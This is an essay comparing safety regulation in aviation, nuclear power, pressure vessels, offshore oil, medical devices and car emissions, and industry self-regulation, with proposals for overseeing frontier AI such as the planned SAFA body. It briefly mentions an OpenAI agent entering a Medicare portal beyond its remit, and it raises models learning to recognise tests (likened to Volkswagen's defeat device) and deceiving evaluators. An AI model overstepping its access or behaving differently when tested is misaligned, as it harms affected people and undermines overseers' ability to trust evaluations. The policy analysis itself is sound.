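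The review's explanation is more useful to other industries, because regulators elsewhere delegate without such disasters. It is also harder to act on, because a regulator needs years to recruit people who understand the product well enough to question its maker, whereas a legislature can ban delegation with a single provision.

The rules for modified aircraft were another weakness. Boeing certified the MAX as a variant of an aircraft from 1967, so it only had to reassess the parts it changed and those the changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects. Boeing also failed to update some certification documents as MCAS developed. A frontier developer that assesses only what is new in each model could also miss the combined effects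 of its changes.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, accepted this but said, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," according to Good Morning America.

### The 2020 reform of aircraft certification

Congress changed the law on aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now have safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The law also prohibits undue pressure on employees who do delegated work and orders the FAA to update its guidance on how pilots interact with automation.

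The FAA must now approve each of these employees itself and appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The U.S. Code allows a manufacturer to appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but only if it has a safety management system and the FAA is satisfied with its controls.

Congress had long encouraged delegation to manufacturers, and in 2018 it told the FAA to streamline certification by making full use of it. According to the notes to the U.S. Code, the 2020 law repealed the 2018 provisions and removed a duty to "delegate fully" to the manufacturer. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, so the 2018 provisions can't explain its approval, but they would have left the FAA with less control over the next aircraft.

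The reform kept delegation in place, but the U.S. Congress also ordered an expert review of how delegation worked for large aircraft. The reviewers reported in 2024 that Boeing had made its delegated employees more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through their pay.

### The ASME code turns experience into formulas

In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed boiler rules, other states passed different ones, and manufacturers wanted a single code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed its first boiler code in 1914. States adopted it into law, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now requires power reactors to follow the code's sections on nuclear components.

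Engineers from manufacturers, operators, insurers and public authorities write the code. Under the usual American rules for safety standards committees, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats. AI committees could copy this rule, but they would first have to find out who their members work for.

Much of the code consists of design requirements. For an ordinary cylindrical pressure vessel, the minimum thickness of the wall is:

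*t* = *PR* / (*SE* − 0.6*P*)

Here *P* is the pressure inside, *R* is the inner radius, *S* is the stress the code allows for the chosen steel, and *E* is a score for the quality of the welds. Suppose a vessel has a radius of one metre, a pressure of 2 megapascals (about 20 times atmospheric pressure) and steel with an allowed stress of 138 megapascals. If the maker X-rays the main welds fully, *E* is 1 and the wall must be at least 14.6 millimetres thick. If the maker does not X-ray them at all, less is known about their quality, so *E* falls to 0.7 for the same type of weld and the wall must be 21 millimetres thick.

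The code also began with wide safety margins and narrowed them slowly. The first edition limited stress to 1/5 of the level at which the steel would break. The limit for ordinary vessels is now 1/3.5, after most of a century of experience.

An inspector from an accredited agency examines the vessel before the maker may stamp it as compliant. The maker pays for the inspection, as AI developers pay their auditors, but the agency often belongs to an insurer. An insurer that covers the vessel has a reason to reject a defective one, because it may have to pay for the damage if the vessel explodes.

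ASME normally publishes a new edition every two years. The NRC reviews each one and names the editions that reactor owners may use, sometimes with extra conditions. NRC approval can come years after ASME publishes an edition, and that delay would be too long for a test of the newest AI models.

### The nuclear regulator begins to calculate risk

American reactor safety also relied at first on fixed rules about accidents. Designers had to show that a plant could survive certain events, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe, even if one safety component failed at the same time. Inspectors had something definite to check, but they could learn little from these rules about which accidents were most likely.

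In 1975 a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks the rules focused on. A review group concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated how uncertain its estimates were, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a small leak and a series of operator errors, the kinds of failure the study had ranked above large pipe breaks, caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

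Engineers make such estimates by following an accident step by step. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 50 years and has two emergency generators, each of which fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power about once in 125,000 years:

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/125,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. The plant would then lose all power about once in 21,500 years, nearly six times the previous risk. Engineers need a good estimate of that fraction, which is much harder to obtain than the failure rate of a single generator.

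The NRC decided in 1995 to use risk calculations more widely, but as a supplement to its engineering rules. Under guidance from 1998, if an owner wants to change a plant's approved design, the NRC regards an increase of less than one in a million per year in the chance of core damage as very small. It will not normally consider an increase of more than one in 100,000 per year. For increases between those limits, the owner also has to show that the plant's total chance of core damage is below one in 10,000 per year. The plant must keep its safety margins and its multiple layers of protection whatever the calculation shows.

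### Where the nuclear calculations fall short

A risk calculation covers only the accidents that analysts include in it. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami far higher than the plant's owner had planned for flooded most of the emergency generators and the electrical equipment they needed. Three reactors melted down. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the owner.

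By the end of 2011, at least five power reactors had melted down, including those at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times the rate estimated in the 1975 study. The comparison is rough, because Chernobyl had a very different design and the study covered only American plants. But the figures give little reason to think the estimate was cautious.

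The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a different kind of accident. In 2001 the NRC, worried about cracks in similar reactors, drafted an order for the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002, partly on the basis of a risk estimate. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure.

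The NRC's inspector general found that the delay was largely intended to limit the owner's financial losses. The risk estimate depended on records of earlier inspections, and the owner later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about those inspections.

The NRC then ordered tougher inspections of reactor lids and in 2008 made an ASME method for those inspections mandatory. AI has no equivalent procedure for changing the tests that every company must run after one company has a near miss.

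### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the most likely cause was a failure to pass on information. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the first one without knowing the valve was missing.

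The platform had a written permit system that should have prevented this, but staff did not follow it properly. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform the month before. Cullen found its inspections too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. He also found that its regulations relied too much on prescribing particular solutions. The department was also responsible for promoting oil production.

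Britain accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It made the Health and Safety Executive responsible for offshore safety, and regulations made in 1992 required each operator to submit a safety case. The operator must identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It may not run the platform until the regulator has accepted the case.

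The new rules left some requirements fixed. Every platform needs a temporary refuge where the crew can survive a fire long enough to escape, and the regulator expected operators to ensure that accidents would destroy it at most once in 1,000 years. Operators could choose how to do this, so the rule combined a written argument with a performance requirement.

No later accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people. The safety case probably helped, but Britain also changed its regulator, and operators installed better valves and moved crew quarters, so nobody can isolate the safety case's effect.

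Safety cases can fail too. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and its crew of 14 died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the company had left more than 40% of the hazards open without making this clear to its customer. An independent adviser had nevertheless supported the case. Haddon-Cave thought everyone had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

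### American medical devices and planned changes

Since 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had legal power to recognise medical device standards written by outside bodies. It publishes a list of the standards it recognises, and it can recognise just part of a standard. A manufacturer may declare that its device meets a recognised standard, which often lets it submit less test data, though the FDA can ask for the results behind the declaration. The manufacturer may also use another method instead.

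One of these standards, IEC 62304, sets stricter requirements for more dangerous software, much as DO-178C does. Its three classes cover software that cannot cause injury, software that can cause minor injury, and software that can cause death or serious injury. A company must document the detailed design of software in the highest class but not in the lowest.

Manufacturers normally need new FDA clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pacemaker better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another application.

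Under 2024 FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, such a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits. Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours on X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners. The protocol would fix the test images in advance and require the new version to find at least as many tumours as the old one, with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company needs a new review if it wants the software to find broken ribs as well.

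This kind of plan is the closest precedent for frequent AI updates, because the regulator approves the test before seeing the result. It works for the tumour software because the company can say what it will change and what would count as an improvement. A frontier developer often cannot predict which abilities the next round of training will produce. It could still use a plan for limited updates, such as a new filter, and submit to a full evaluation when the model exceeds the agreed limits.

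### The PIP breast implants

In Europe, notified bodies rather than a public agency certify higher-risk medical devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to examine its quality system for breast implants. PIP then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel named in its documents. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A French court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

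TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV did not test the implants or examine the company's purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany, but a Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent towards other women.

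The EU had begun to tighten the rules in 2013. Its current regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. It also subjects the notified bodies to stricter supervision. Too few notified bodies qualified under the new rules in time to examine all the existing devices, so in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines by several years. Europe could face the same shortage with AI, since BSI and DEKRA were still waiting for their designation in the autumn of 2026.

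The PIP fraud also suggests that AI auditors should check a developer's account against its purchase records, electricity bills and server logs.

### Volkswagen's software that recognised the test

Governments limit the nitrogen oxides in car exhaust because these gases damage the lungs. Until 2017 the European approval test took place only in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The American approval test worked similarly. A fixed test makes results comparable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what the test involves.

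Volkswagen used this knowledge to cheat. When its software inferred from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and journey length that the car was on a test stand, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them. European and American law already clearly prohibited such "defeat devices", so only the check was inadequate.

Outsiders found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so a clean diesel car was possible.

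The results appeared in May 2014, but they could not show why the emissions were so high. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve them. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference, and in September 2015 it admitted cheating. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

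European officials had less excuse for missing it, because the Commission's own research centre had published on-road measurements in 2011 that showed diesel cars emitting far more than the limit. A European Parliament inquiry committee later criticised the Commission and the member states for not acting on such evidence. In December 2020 the Court of Justice confirmed that software which improves emission control when it detects an approval test is a defeat device, even if the same improvement sometimes occurs in normal driving.

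Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass a test on the road. Regulators accepted that it was less precise than the laboratory test because it was much harder to cheat. Traffic and weather vary, and portable equipment is less accurate, so the first version allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, which for a diesel car meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later reduced the factor to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams.

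An AI evaluator could make the same trade by comparing a privacy-protected sample of real use with the formal test results. This would work for refusals and ordinary errors, but poorly for dangerous capabilities that real use almost never calls for.

### What carries over to AI

The lessons from institutional failures apply most directly to AI, since an AI regulator can also lack specialists and an AI auditor can also announce its visits in advance. The technical methods are harder to transfer because they relied on known causes of failure, years of operating data, stable designs and a narrow stated use. Frontier AI has less of all four, but the gap is often smaller than it looks.

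Engineers understand how steel cracks well enough to write a formula for the thickness of a boiler, but no such formula predicts a model's behaviour from its parameters. Ordinary software has no such formula either, which is why DO-178C regulates how people write and check it. Language models differ from ordinary software mainly in traceability. At its higher levels, DO-178C calls for developers to link each part of the code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the billions of parameters in a language model.

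The difference in operating data between AI and these industries is mostly one of degree. Airlines recently had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and investigators studied each one. Popular chatbots have many users, but developers have no common system for recording what goes wrong. Regulators could create one, although it would still contain little about catastrophes, a problem nuclear engineers also face.

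Aircraft designs are more stable than AI models, but the Boeing 737 accumulated half a century of changes, and the last set led to fatal crashes. A recruitment tool can have a stated use as narrow as a medical device's, but the general-purpose model it is built on cannot.

| What the older fields relied on | How frontier AI compares | Degree or kind? | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known causes of failure | Developers can't trace most behaviour to a part of the model | Kind for traceability, degree for the rest | Duties that grow with the possible harm; wide margins at first |
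| Years of operating data | Heavy use, but few shared records and frequent new models | Degree | Common incident reports; tests that change after a near miss |
| Stable designs | New models within months, with abilities that are hard to predict | Degree | Advance approval of limited changes; fresh review of the whole system after larger ones |
| A narrow stated use | Almost any use for the model itself | Kind for the model, degree for products built on it | Device-style rules for specific products |
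| Tests that resemble real use | A model may learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to | Degree for detection, kind for proving intent | Measurement in real use; unannounced checks |
| Accidents as the main danger | Attackers also search for weaknesses | Degree | Little from failure rates; more from computer security |
| Power to ground or recall a product | A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not copied weights | Kind once the weights are public | Stricter checks before release than after it |
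| A regulator whose approval the maker needs | Most AI laws require no approval before release | Neither; legislators can change it | The leverage that made Volkswagen confess |

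## Can developers set and police their own standards?

Most AI laws let a developer release a frontier model without a regulator's approval. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to do some of a regulator's work through a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds or runs to set and enforce rules for its members. American brokers, nuclear operators, power companies and chemical manufacturers have tried versions of this, with very different results.

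### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

The plan began with Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a US standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers.

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "frontier-class". A developer with such a model would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure what the model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and look for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

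The compute thresholds in EU and Californian law can miss a capable model trained with relatively little compute. Defining the frontier by test scores avoids this problem, but whoever chooses the benchmarks also decides which companies the rules cover. Hassabis expected the body to write its tests in consultation with developers at first and to build secret tests later. Until then, a developer could train its model to pass tests that the developer had helped write.

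Hassabis proposed that developers hand over models "up to 30 days" before release. This sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model three days before release and still comply. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the aviation regulator with the power from the first day to block a model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but, as Kahn reported, said in effect that a voluntary scheme needs a precise plan for becoming mandatory.

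### The public version stalls

Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the body could start work "before year-end". The administration seemed interested. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that officials were considering a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The SEC's powers cover securities markets, so Congress would probably have had to extend them before the SEC could make AI developers follow such a body's rules.

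The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both may be right. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

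OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. An October report that SAFA had formally launched is unconfirmed.

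Hassabis had wanted the government to supervise the body and eventually keep models that failed its tests off the market, but SAFA, as the September reports describe it, has nobody to do either.

### What SAFA would do, and what is undecided

李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
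- specifying how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The third task could be the most useful in the short term. Developers have made many promises since 2023, often in words that each company can interpret for itself. A common text would make it easier to see who had broken a promise.

The planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some of the planners doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests. How SAFA and CAISI would divide the work is also undecided, as is who could join SAFA. The planners do not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although a developer could be included later if one of its models reached SAFA's capability threshold.

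The group had discussed candidates for the leading posts but had not approached all of them. They include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar and, as possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes of the evaluation organisation METR and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Barnes and Christiano know the subject unusually well. But METR could end up running tests under SAFA's rules, and Christiano would be advising on standards for a company his foundation controls, so each would probably have to give up their current post to look independent.

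### How it would differ from the Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds research, publishes recommended practices and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not certify auditors or decide whether a model is ready for release, and members face no formal penalty for ignoring its recommendations.

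SAFA would go further by writing rules for incident reports and deciding who is qualified to audit. On paper this matters, because an outsider can check whether a company followed a rule more easily than whether it took advice. But Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without such powers, it could end up like the Forum, only with more detailed documents. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern.

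### FINRA: compulsory membership and a public supervisor

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the business, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as described in Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees.

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the American public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm can no longer trade securities with the public.

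The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's new rules, usually after asking for public comment. A firm can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC, and the SEC can withdraw FINRA's registration. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the case, because a private body may not exercise that much government power on its own.

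Critics still consider FINRA too lenient. In 2009 a committee appointed by FINRA found that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion, years before the authorities stopped him. More recently, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that sue brokers, identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year, according to Kahn. SLCG's clients benefit from a stricter FINRA, so its count may be too high, but it is still surprising that FINRA did not restrict a single firm.

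FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Suppose a firm would have to spend $20 million a year to supervise its staff properly, and FINRA fines it $15 million every three years for not doing so. The fines average $5 million a year, so the firm saves $15 million a year by breaking the rules. SAFA would need much larger penalties to have any effect on a frontier developer, because delaying a leading model by a month could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

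### INPO: nuclear operators inspect each other

In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, although no law requires membership.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, reads records and grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant knows that peers have seen its grade. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires operators to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

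The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the operators' main reason for cooperating. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant, so each operator had a stake in how the worst plant was run.

Rees's best-known case is Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised its management for years with little success. In March 1987 the nuclear regulator, the NRC, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the plant's owner, and the company's president and chairman both left. Peer pressure helped change the management, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. Companies running nuclear plants also knew that the NRC could act if INPO failed to persuade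 them.

American reactors now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in 1980. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, and neither organisation caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse early.

AI developers are also affected by each other's failures, to some extent. After one OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal, Australia announced rules for every frontier company. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Musk has proposed that competing developers test each other's models before release, which is close to INPO's method. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were utilities with their own territories, so they had little to lose by showing a visitor from another utility how they worked. A Google engineer who spent two weeks with an unreleased OpenAI model would learn things very valuable to Google. An AI version of INPO would need inspectors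 who work for the authority itself and cannot return to a competitor for some time.

### Electricity standards become mandatory

In 1968, three years after a blackout, American power companies set up a reliability council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It published standards for running the grid, but they were voluntary, and NERC could not fine companies that ignored them.

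On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault silenced the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, the local utility. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint task force of the two governments found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

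Congress did so in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC as the official standards organisation the next year, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007. They apply to everyone who owns, operates or uses the main grid. Industry experts still draft and vote on them, but FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a neglected subject. The maximum penalty was initially $1 million per violation per day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

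NERC could supply standards so soon after the new law because it had spent decades writing them. This is the best argument for starting SAFA before Congress acts. If Congress later wants mandatory tests, it could adopt a body that already has staff, methods and some experience of what goes wrong.

Setting standards can still be slow when the industry drafts them. After a cold spell shut down power plants in Texas and neighbouring states in 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners protect their equipment against frost, but the advice remained voluntary. In February 2021 a worse storm cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and over 200 people died. The first mandatory standards on preparing plants for cold took effect in April 2023.

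### Responsible Care: a programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. For the first decade or so, companies reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

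Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants, belonging to roughly 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The firms had to report their toxic emissions to the US government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit. They measured how far each firm was above or below that level, and how this changed over time.

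Firms that polluted more for their size and industry were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving others to pay for it.

Companies chose whether to join, so members might have done badly for reasons unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution across their sample fell by about 4% a year.

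The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. The most likely explanation is that members had a reason to follow the advice on accidents even without penalties. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours.

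If SAFA has no penalties either, its standards will probably work best for risks that could hurt the developers themselves. A company wants to stop thieves from copying its model and might welcome a common standard for doing so. It has less reason to spend months searching old test logs for signs that an agent broke into somebody else's server.

The association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. SAFA at least plans to start with qualified auditors, which Responsible Care lacked during the years these studies cover.

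### A boiler standard as a weapon against a competitor

Competitors who write standards together can also use them to keep others out of the market. The leading American case concerns the ASME boiler code, though the code has a good safety record.

In the early 1970s, McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version with a time delay. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the boiler code covering these devices. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for an insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code.

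ASME passed the letter to the same chairman, who wrote a reply that cast doubt on such devices. An ASME official sent the reply out on the society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe.

Hydrolevel sued, and in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the society had not known of the scheme or gained from it. The Court reasoned that people relied on the reply only because it came from ASME, and that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. A standards body therefore has to monitor its own volunteers.

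Six years later the Supreme Court heard a cruder case. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wiring, had paid for about 230 people to attend a standards meeting and vote against plastic conduit. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Court refused to treat this as ordinary lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust law.

SAFA could face the same problem with a routine technical question. Suppose a customer asks whether an open-source model with an unusual filter meets SAFA's standard, and an engineer from one of the founding companies drafts the answer. A cautious "no" might be honest, but it would also protect the engineer's employer from competition with a cheaper product.

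### Cohere's "cartel" charge and the request for a waiver

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Consistent with that position, Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in November in signing the Paris call, whose signatories agreed to develop common technical standards, as reported in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

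Hassabis anticipated part of the complaint in his essay. He proposed a board with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Under his plan, any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and companies below the threshold would be exempt from testing.

The exemption spares small companies the cost of the tests but gives them no say in the rules. A company that grew past the threshold would have to follow standards that its largest competitors had already written. Hassabis also expected the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige". If customers saw it as a mark of quality, the founders would control a commercial advantage as well as a safety rule.

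Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate. He was concerned that coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier. Zuckerberg thinks coordination is unnecessary because developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

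The strength of the case for an antitrust exemption depends on what developers want to agree on. American courts usually judge a common technical standard by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition, so developers could probably agree on how to test a model for dangerous cyber capabilities without a new law. A 2004 law also limits the damages that certain standards bodies can face, but it does not protect the companies that take part, and it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, which one run by three companies might not have.

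An agreement to slow down is much riskier. Amodei has called for one, and Hassabis says the body he proposes might coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. Courts normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever its motives. The developers can therefore reasonably argue that they need some legal protection to slow down together, though Ferguson's worry about granting it with nobody in charge is also reasonable.

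A public supervisor could address both points. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the SEC's supervision of the stock exchanges protected their fixed commission rates from an antitrust suit. The three developers went ahead without the government, so they may have lost legal protection as well as oversight.

### Which conditions SAFA would meet

| Body | Who takes part | What can happen to a member that fails | Public supervision |
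|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Almost all brokers, by law | Fine, suspension or expulsion from the business | The SEC approves most rules and reviews penalties |
| INPO | All US nuclear operators, under pressure from their insurer | Bad grades among peers, higher premiums | None directly, but the NRC can close a plant |
| NERC before 2007 | Power companies, voluntarily | Nothing formal | Little |
| NERC since 2007 | All owners, operators and users of the main grid, by law | Fines | FERC approves standards and can demand new ones |
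| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of the trade association | In practice, almost nothing | None |
| SAFA, as planned | Three founders; others undecided | Not stated | None |

FINRA, INPO and today's NERC all have flaws, but each can act against a company that would prefer to ignore it. A company cannot easily stay outside these bodies, someone else checks its work, and a bad result costs it money or worse. A public authority with its own powers also backs each body, even INPO, which belongs entirely to the industry. NERC before 2007 and Responsible Care lacked most of these features.

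SAFA would probably meet the condition about outside checks, since it plans to support independent testing and set qualifications for auditors, although developers would presumably still choose and pay those auditors. It does not yet meet the other conditions. Meta, which opposed new federal rules and refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, would initially be outside SAFA. The White House Accord includes Meta but is only a pledge. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, calls this kind of self-policing "no substitute for hard law". ARI likewise argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should inform the rules but not write them.

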